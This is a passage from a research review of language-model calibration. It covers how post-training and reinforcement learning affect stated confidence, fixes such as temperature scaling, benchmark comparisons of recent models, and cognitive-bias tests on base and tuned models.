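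On mathematics, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On GPQA, the larger model scored 59.9% after RLVR and 58.0% after CALIBER, but only 42.8% after RLCR. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, showed no such drop. Both models answered only about 5% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly, and CALIBER's ECE there was still 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one.

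*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* traces another limit to the confidences a model states before this training begins. In three open models, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was concentrated at high values even when the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on what the model actually writes, so it rarely tries out low confidence. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to the score behind that probability is

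$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average expected reward over all the confidences the model might state. A confidence that the model states once in a thousand replies gets only a thousandth of this difference, even if it is the right one.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A reward can therefore correct average confidence without making confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This doesn't always happen, since *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that RLCR raised the same model's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

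As a remedy, the researchers propose instruction tuning the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence, which is the average of the question's success rate and the reply's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If half the replies to a question are correct, the targets are 75% for the correct ones and 25% for the wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only in correct replies. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

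### Correcting the probabilities afterward

Developers can also correct the finished model's probabilities without changing its training. A single temperature of 2.5 corrected much of the miscalibration in Anthropic's early RLHF model. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that one temperature is too crude, because RLHF may distort confidence more on some inputs than on others. They added a small network that uses the language model's internal state to set a temperature for each token.

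They trained this network on general instructions and answers. The training loss rewarded probability on the language model's top token when that token was right, and pushed the probabilities toward an even spread when it was wrong.

For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, accuracy stayed at 47.4%, because temperature scaling doesn't reorder the answer options. ECE was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. The Brier score fell from 0.313 to 0.227 with adaptive temperatures. Assigning 47.4% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.249, so the probabilities corrected with adaptive temperatures carried some information about which answers were right.

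This was a hard test for the single temperature, because Xie and colleagues fitted it to ordinary instruction data, in which few tokens carry the answer to a question. Its poor result doesn't rule out that another single temperature would have worked on MMLU.

Adaptive temperatures helped less on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They removed much of the same model's overconfidence, lowering its ECE from 0.507 to 0.197, but its Brier score was still 0.264. That is worse than the 0.218 it would have scored if its confidence in every answer had been 32.2%, its average accuracy.

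*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* instead retrains the model on questions with known answers. The paper blames poor calibration on preference collapse, its name for a tuned model's tendency to favor one answer too strongly. The researchers fine-tuned four preference-tuned models on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice sets and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sets:

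| Model | ECE before | With one temperature | After fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

ECE fell from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7%, and accuracy rose slightly in every model. The fine-tuning used ordinary log loss on the correct letter, and adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. This fits the theory that models lose calibration when training stops using a proper loss and can regain it when training uses one again. Fine-tuning also lowered ECE in all four models on a science test not used in training. For Tülu 3 and Vicuna, however, adjusting a single temperature did as well or better on that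 test.

The paper calls models like these calibratable, meaning they can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Models above the paper's accuracy threshold are non-calibratable. They can't reach zero ECE, and lowering their calibration error may reduce their accuracy. The researchers don't know where the threshold lies for any real network, so they infer a model's category from how it behaves in training.

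To reach the non-calibratable side, they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. Tülu 3's accuracy rose to 83.4%, and its ECE was 0.090, worse than after the simpler fine-tuning. But both versions scored about 80% on the outside science test. The extra 19 points seem to reflect familiarity with these question sets rather than better reasoning, so this result is weak evidence that better reasoning must harm calibration.

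### Is the loss a price of higher accuracy?

The fine-tuning experiment comes closest to answering this for preference tuning, because it also checked whether the tuning's benefits survived. Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of its replies, was 21.4% before fine-tuning and 22.6% after. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it went from 44.6% to 45.0%. The model recovered its calibration on exam questions and kept both its accuracy and the quality of its replies. The benefits of preference tuning therefore don't require poor calibration, at least for answer probabilities on familiar kinds of questions.

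Miscalibration this severe may not be the usual result. The researchers deliberately chose poorly calibrated models and passed over Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B because it was already reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, whether improving calibration reduces accuracy depends on the method. RLCR lowered GPQA accuracy by 17 points in one model and by almost nothing in another, while the methods that separate the rewards or ask for confidence twice kept most or all of the accuracy. Nothing in these results suggests that a model has to be overconfident to reason well. However, none of these methods reliably produces confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions.

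## How confident released models say they are, and how users respond

Stated confidence is the kind that chatbot users see, and researchers can test it on any released model because they need only the model's text. But companies rarely release the base versions of their best-known models, so a test of ChatGPT or Claude can show how overconfident the product is, but not how much of that overconfidence came from tuning.

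### Asking the model how sure it is

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five tuned models on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled replies, which they used to estimate answer probabilities because many of the companies didn't provide token probabilities. One prompt asked for a single guess and the probability that it was right. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) for three of the models:

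| Model | Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Agreement among samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Agreement among samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
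| Claude 2 | Agreement among samples | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.409 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.072 | 0.204 | 0.345 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.274 |

Stated confidence usually had the lower error, often by half or more. But on SciQ and TruthfulQA, the large reductions came only when the model gave four guesses. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. A simpler explanation may be that a model that has to divide its confidence among four guesses has less left for the first.

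These results complicate the claim that RLHF worsens calibration, which rests largely on measurements of answer probabilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 plot. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's answer probabilities. But a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten can still report 70% confidence. Sharpening the answer distribution makes samples agree, but it doesn't necessarily erase what the model has learned about when it tends to be wrong.

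Stated confidence recovers more of this information on some questions than on others. After the researchers corrected each measure with a single temperature, stated confidence with one guess lost its advantage on TriviaQA, where GPT-4's Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.077 for agreement. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was still much better, with a score of 0.227 compared with 0.362.

The calibration gap between stated confidence and answer probabilities may be smaller in later models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models and found that stated confidence was often only slightly better calibrated. But they had asked the models to reason first, and a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will give the letter C a very high probability, however uncertain it was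 earlier.

### Six models compared with their base versions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* avoids the problem of the missing base model by using open models from three families. The researchers tested each one on MMLU before and after post-training, with chat formatting for the tuned version:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, answer probability | ECE, stated percentage |
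|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.348 → 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.173 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.454 → 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.404 → 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.456 → 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.521 → 0.677 |

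Accuracy rose and calibration got worse in every model, as the popular claim predicts, but the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The ECE of answer probabilities rose by an average of 15.8 points. Chat formatting accounted for 2.7 of those points, a much smaller share than Huang and colleagues found when they counted near-certain errors.

Some of the accuracy gains may be due to chance. Fifteen of the paper's 18 accuracy figures are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, too few to establish a gain of under two points in a single model. The ECE figures probably cover only the chosen answers, although the researchers write that they included the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did. By that method, a model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy would score only about 0.21, half the reported 0.421, even if it gave every chosen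 answer 100% confidence.

The last column seems to contradict Terranova and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence. The procedure may explain the difference. In this experiment, the researchers asked each model about all four options, one at a time, so three-quarters of the answers it judged were wrong. A model that states high confidence in any answer it is shown will do badly on this test, even if it states sensible confidence in its own answers.

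### An answer presented as the model's own

The researchers next tested whether a tuned model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed it a question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's turn, where the model's own replies go, or in the user's message. They measured confidence as a percentage, as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability of the word "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

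Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. On MMLU, the average difference across the six models was 18 percentage points for stated percentages, 27 for phrases and 16 for the probability of "true". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model favor the user's answer.

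Some extra confidence in one's own answer is reasonable. A student who usually gets 80% on an exam has good reason to trust an answer in their own handwriting more than a stranger's. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented every option as the model's choice, including ones it would have rejected, so they gave it false evidence. But the effect also appeared on GSM8K, where the models had generated the answers themselves. Presenting these answers as the model's own raised stated confidence by 10 percentage points. It also raised ECE by 0.08, whereas ECE would have fallen if the extra confidence had been justified.

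The two prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), so the position in the conversation may not explain the whole effect. Base models have no assistant role, which makes it hard to test whether tuning created the tendency.

Developers can use the effect to reduce a model's overconfidence without retraining, by presenting its answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. Some overconfidence remains. Across the three measures, a model's confidences in the four options of a question totaled 198% to 315% on average when the answers were presented as its own, and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

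### Has calibration improved as accuracy rose?

A few outside tests of recent models report both accuracy and calibration. The largest is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by accuracy and reports their calibration error based on stated confidence. This error resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the model names for eight of Scale's results from May 2026. The last column below is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the calibration error a model would have if it claimed to be certain of every answer.

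| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Calibration has improved along with accuracy, but much of the improvement comes simply from models giving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is far lower than Nova Pro's, but only three points lower than it would be if the model always claimed to be certain. Nova Pro's error is 16 points lower by the same comparison. GPT-5.4 Pro has made real progress, with an error 18 points lower.

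Models with almost the same accuracy can have very different calibration errors. On Scale Labs' fuller list from late 2026, one model has 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, while Gemini has 46.4% accuracy and an error of 51. Two others have accuracies of 20.3% and 19.4%, with errors of 34 and 65. Higher accuracy doesn't require poor calibration or guarantee good calibration.

The way the organizers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence, at least in older models. Written-answer questions had to stump several leading models of the time before a human reviewer would see them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of its answers to 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A test made of those 20 questions would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The organizers didn't use later models to select questions, so the effect is weaker for them, and their calibration would appear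 to improve even if their confidence had not changed. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the organizers partly replicated this finding.

Some of these models look much better on questions that were not selected for the models' failures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. Opus was slightly underconfident on all four kinds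 of question.

Not all of the models were well calibrated, though. Five of the 15 had worse Brier scores than someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence, who would score about 0.19. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

More recent models still make confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers with confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 15 with confidence below 50.

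That proportion alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated model can also make most of its errors at high confidence. If it gave 900 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, it would make 90 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so 64% of its errors would be at 90% confidence. But the paper also reports that the models routinely stated 90–100% confidence and were right far less often than that. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in this range, while Fable 5's confidence varied more.

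### Does longer reasoning help?

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model then guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability for any guess, so the researchers can change the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

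Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' guesses were only slightly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), so accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration. The average correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

But these were different models, and the chat group included small and old ones such as Claude Haiku 3. The researchers had also asked the chat models to reason step by step, so the comparison reflects training and size more than whether a model wrote out its steps. LifeEval may also favor reasoning, because a model that knows roughly how ages at death are distributed can calculate the probability it should state, which it usually can't do for a trivia answer.

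ConfidenceBench tested GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so extra reasoning helped only up to the standard setting. The gain may come partly from accuracy rather than better calibration, because a confident model's Brier score also falls when it gets more answers right.

Earlier, Tian and colleagues had concluded that step-by-step prompting didn't improve the calibration of stated confidence. ChatGPT's ECE was higher on all three question sets when it reasoned in writing first than when it gave its answer and confidence together. But the reasoning version asked for the confidence in a second message, and its ECE was slightly lower on all three sets than that of a two-message version without reasoning (0.110 against 0.131 on TriviaQA, for example). Much of the apparent harm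 from reasoning may therefore come from asking for the confidence in a later message.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built around unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer.

These results concern different abilities. Reasoning can help a model work out a probability from facts it has learned, but it doesn't reliably help the model detect that a question has no answer or that its own reasoning has gone wrong, as with the overconfident models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

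### Is the overconfidence human?

Psychology experiments since the 1970s have found that people are most overconfident on hard tests and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found this hard–easy effect in models too. Across all their question sets, the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

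LifeEval shows the same pattern with the type of question held constant. When a guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%.

Models do resemble people here, but that is weak evidence that they learned the error from people. A system that always reports 80% confidence would be 15 points underconfident on a test where it gets 95% right and 30 points overconfident on one where it gets 50% right. Any source of confidence that responds too little to difficulty will produce a hard–easy effect, and Michael and colleagues favor this kind of explanation for people too.

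They also measured how little each model's confidence responded to difficulty. On their scale, 0 means that overconfidence doesn't change with difficulty, and 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, close to the hypothetical system that always reports the same confidence.

Rounding is a more distinctive human habit. The chat models' confidences were multiples of 5% in 91% of cases, and the reasoning models' in 61%. If models picked whole percentages at random, the figure would be about 21%. This suggests that the models imitate how people write numbers, but rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number far too little to explain a 20- or 30-point gap.

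A fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same questions. Michael and colleagues tested no people, and ConfidenceBench tested only one, a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105, close to the best models' scores. Someone with the same accuracy who reported 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, a smaller improvement on the 0.143 it would have scored by reporting confidence equal to its accuracy every time. Like the best models, the volunteer was modestly underconfident about the unknowable facts. These results come from one careful person who could look things up, so they aren't evidence about people in general.

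The tests can't show how RLHF affected the pattern either, because all 11 models in the hard–easy study had already been through post-training. Michael and colleagues suggest that RLHF might raise stated confidence if users prefer an assured tone, but testing this would require giving LifeEval to the same model before and after preference tuning.

### How readers take a model's words

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that users adjust their trust in a model based on how confident it sounds, citing Steyvers and colleagues (2025). They add that people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant, citing Kim and colleagues (2024) and Zhou and colleagues.

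In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, readers relied on most of the emphatic replies they saw, although released models' emphatic answers to other questions were right only about half the time. The wording was somewhat informative, but readers gave it much more weight than it deserved.

Part of the problem is that the probability readers attach to a phrase differs from how often a model is right when it uses that phrase. Tian and colleagues had models express their confidence by choosing from a list of phrases, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They then converted each phrase to a probability using either a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean or the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen that phrase.

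GPT-4's ECE was 0.148 on SciQ and 0.241 on TruthfulQA when its phrases were converted to probabilities with the survey's numbers, and 0.028 and 0.082 when they were converted with the model's own past accuracy for each phrase. The same change lowered Claude 2's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.381 to 0.099. The phrases were the same in both calculations, so most of the error came from the gap between what people take them to mean and how often the model is right when it uses them. A developer could reduce that gap by showing users the model's past accuracy beside each phrase, but the right numbers depend on the subject. On TriviaQA, the survey's numbers worked slightly better for GPT-4, with an ECE of 0.051 against 0.056.

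## Psychology tests on released models

Psychologists have collected questions that many people get wrong in the same way, and researchers can test whether language models make the same mistakes. Three studies did this in 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Human-like errors on trick problems became rare with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Tuned models showed more human-like bias than base models when choosing between gambles and judging logic. On survey questions, chat models reacted less than their base versions to wording that sways people, but more to typos.

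### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, consists of three short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x+1.00$, so

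$$x+(x+1.00)=1.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=0.05.$$

The ball costs 5 cents. In another problem, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days, so they cover half of it after 47 days, not 24. In the third, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, so 100 machines take 5 minutes, not 100, to make 100 widgets.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 50 new versions of each problem so that a model couldn't repeat a memorized answer. It also used 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. One new illusion asked where whales have their gills. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, answered that they are on the sides of the head, just behind the blowhole.

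The most striking figures come from a preprint of the same work, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. There, text-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the reflection problems. Over all 200 tasks it was right 10.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT and 97% for GPT-4. The published figures are somewhat different:

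| Model | Reflection problems: right | Reflection problems: tempting wrong answer | Illusions: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 88% |

Over all 200 tasks, these figures work out to about 63% for the GPT-3.5 version and 94% for GPT-4. The researchers also gave the tasks to 455 people, who solved 38% of the reflection problems and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. Text-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did.

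text-davinci-003 could do the arithmetic. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball problems, it solved all of them, and it solved 98% of the lily-pad problems once they no longer mentioned doubling or tripling. Models without any tuning also make the error. The base models BLOOM and LLaMA gave the tempting answer in 56% and 63% of cases, as the error-removal account would predict for models that have learned only from human text.

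### What changed between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT

OpenAI had already used RLHF on text-davinci-003, the model that fell for the traps most of the time, so these results don't show that RLHF removes human-like errors. Scale, the company that supplied the human feedback, confirms in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that OpenAI trained the model with PPO and a reward model. The previous version, text-davinci-002, had only supervised training on human-written examples and highly rated model outputs.

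Hagendorff and colleagues write that OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by fine-tuning text-davinci-003 for chat. The comparison is therefore between an RLHF model and a further-tuned version of it. They speculate that a richer form of RLHF, in which OpenAI's trainers played both the user and the assistant, could explain the difference. OpenAI's TruthfulQA result is better evidence that tuning removes errors, because it compares GPT-4 with its own base model.

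Another possible explanation is that the chat models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering (in 97% of replies for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4), while text-davinci-003 answered in a phrase or a sentence. The published version tests this explanation in both directions.

First the researchers ended each problem with an instruction to solve it using algebra. Text-davinci-003 then wrote out steps every time, and its share of tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. But its share of right answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because many of its attempts went wrong in some other way. A vaguer instruction, "Let's think step by step", had less effect. In the preprint, 70.7% of the answers given after that instruction were still the tempting one.

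Then they told the chat models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, and the written reasoning disappeared completely. The GPT-3.5 version's accuracy didn't change significantly, while GPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and GPT-4 gave the tempting answer 10% of the time. Writing out the steps therefore explains very little of the gap between text-davinci-003 and its successors. The chat models had become better at answering directly, perhaps because they had trained on many worked solutions.

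Familiarity with the puzzles could also explain ChatGPT's results. Hagendorff and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 solved examples of the same type before each new problem. On the widget problems, where the right answer repeats a number from the question, two examples raised accuracy from 2% to 92%. On the lily-pad problems, where the rule is to subtract one, seven examples raised it from 12% to 92%. On the bat-and-ball problems, 30 examples raised it from 0% to 78%. If OpenAI's training data contained enough puzzles like these, ChatGPT could have learned the rules without becoming more reflective.

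The researchers consider this less likely for the illusions, which have no shared formula. Even so, giving the model ten solved examples raised its accuracy on the illusions from 18% to more than 64%. Every example contained a false assumption, so the model may have learned to expect one.

### Gambles and arguments

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, started from base models, and they found the opposite trend. One of their tests is the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The model chooses between two options in each of these situations:

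| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Treatment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

Option A has the higher expected value in both the control ($800 against $750) and the treatment ($3,200 against $3,000). The treatment multiplies both chances of winning by four and changes nothing else. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably take the sure $3,000, but under the usual theory of rational choice they should then prefer B in the control as well. Many people instead choose A in the control and B in the treatment.

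The bias score measures the switch. With option B as the target, it is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{target choices in treatment}}{N_T}-\frac{\text{target choices in control}}{N_C},$$

where $N_T$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of questions in each condition. A model that picks the target in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20. A score of zero means no shift, and a negative score means a shift away from the human pattern.

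Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be rubies. People tend to accept the argument anyway, since its conclusion is true. The control replaces the real things with invented words such as "zint" and "thade". In the decoy effect, shoppers choosing between two products become more likely to buy one of them when a similar but clearly worse product is added.

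| Bias | GPT-3 davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | Mistral 7B (base) | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy, cheaper product as target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
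| Decoy, dearer product as target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF both amplify bias. Most of the increase in belief bias came before RLHF, with text-davinci-002 accounting for 0.51 of the 0.61 increase on invalid arguments and 0.19 of the 0.21 increase on valid ones. The certainty effect is stronger evidence that RLHF amplifies bias, since nearly two-thirds of that increase came with text-davinci-003. But OpenAI didn't disclose what else it had changed between the two versions.

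Human judgment can also shape a model trained without RLHF. For example, text-davinci-002 was trained partly on model outputs that people had rated highly, so raters' preferences could have influenced it. Mistral 7B Instruct and Flan-T5 are cleaner examples, because their developers used only instruction tuning. Flan-T5 was tuned on conventional language tasks rather than assistant-style replies. Its belief bias on valid arguments still rose from −0.03 in the base model to 0.50, without any reward for pleasing raters.

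GPT-4 only partly continues the trend. With one example in the prompt to show the format, its certainty score was 0.20, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003, and its belief bias was also slightly lower. But its decoy score for the more expensive product was higher, at 0.38 compared with zero. The example was an unrelated choice, yet without it text-davinci-003's certainty score was 0.67, so the size of these biases depends a good deal on the prompt.

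### A model that can't do the task can't show the bias

The near-zero scores of the base models are the weakest part of this evidence. Itzhak and colleagues mention that davinci almost always chose the last option in the decoy tests, whatever it was. They presented the options in every possible order, so it is easy to work out what such a model would score. With two products, the target comes last half the time. With three, it comes last a third of the time. The bias score is then

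$$\tfrac13-\tfrac12\approx-0.17,$$

and davinci scored −0.17 and −0.15. In the certainty test there are two options in both conditions, so always choosing the last one gives $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, which is exactly what davinci scored. The researchers report the habit only for the decoy tests, but the zero is no evidence that davinci weighed the gambles rationally. A model that calls every argument valid would likewise score zero for belief bias.

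The competence problem is that a model can't fall for a trap unless it understands the question well enough for the trap to work. In the reflection study, the smallest GPT models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because their answers made no sense (GPT-1 answered one problem with "a lot"). Their low rate isn't a sign of rationality. GPT-3 curie, a mid-sized version, gave the tempting answer 21% of the time, and the much larger davinci versions gave it 70–90% of the time. If tuning helps a model understand the questions, its bias score can rise even if the tuning taught it no bias. Itzhak and colleagues found that accuracy on the logic problems and belief bias rose together across the three davinci models. They took this as a sign that better accuracy doesn't cure bias, but it is also what the competence problem predicts.

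A model's overall error rate is a poor measure of human-like bias. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave several models classic reasoning tasks, and most of their wrong answers were not the ones people give. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 21.7% of its responses.

Differences in how the base and tuned models were scored add to the difficulty. Base models tended to reply to a question with more questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, correcting for answers that are likely in any context. They scored the tuned models on their written answers. Small checks suggested that the correction made little difference for tuned models, but that doesn't show what the base models would have chosen if they had reliably answered in text.

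One result suggests that at least one base model already had the bias. When the researchers added a few unrelated choices to the prompt, such as whether to buy a white or a black shirt, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Mistral 7B Instruct had scored 0.29 without examples. None of the examples involved gambles, so they probably helped by showing that the task was to choose an option. The other base models stayed near zero, so it remains unclear whether they had the bias too.

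A good test of bias checks competence separately. Hagendorff and colleagues did this for the illusions. When a question put the Sagrada Família in the wrong city and the model still answered that Antoni Gaudí was the architect, they reset the model and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion error only if the second was correct. For gambles, a researcher could ask the model to choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and an 80% chance of $3,000. If the model chose the smaller prize, its other choices between gambles would not be worth testing for bias.

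### Survey answers that shift with the wording

In the survey study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided the difference in scoring by asking both base and chat models for the letter of an option, 50 times per question. They mainly compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, in three sizes. Meta made the chat versions with both instruction tuning and RLHF.

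The researchers took questions from Pew Research Center surveys and changed them in ways known to sway people. One question asks whether the United States has become more united or more divided since the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version asks whether the respondent wouldn't agree that it has become more united, because people tend to agree with survey questions. Other changes reversed the order of the options, replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", or removed the middle of a scale. As a control, the researchers added typos and scrambled letters, which generally don't change people's answers. They made 2,578 pairs of questions in all.

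The chat models reacted less than the base models to most of the changes that sway people, particularly changes of wording. Removing the middle option was the exception. The chat models reacted more to the typos and scrambled letters. Both versions of a model shifted significantly in 29 settings, and the chat version shifted more in 23 of them. On average, its shift was 81% larger.

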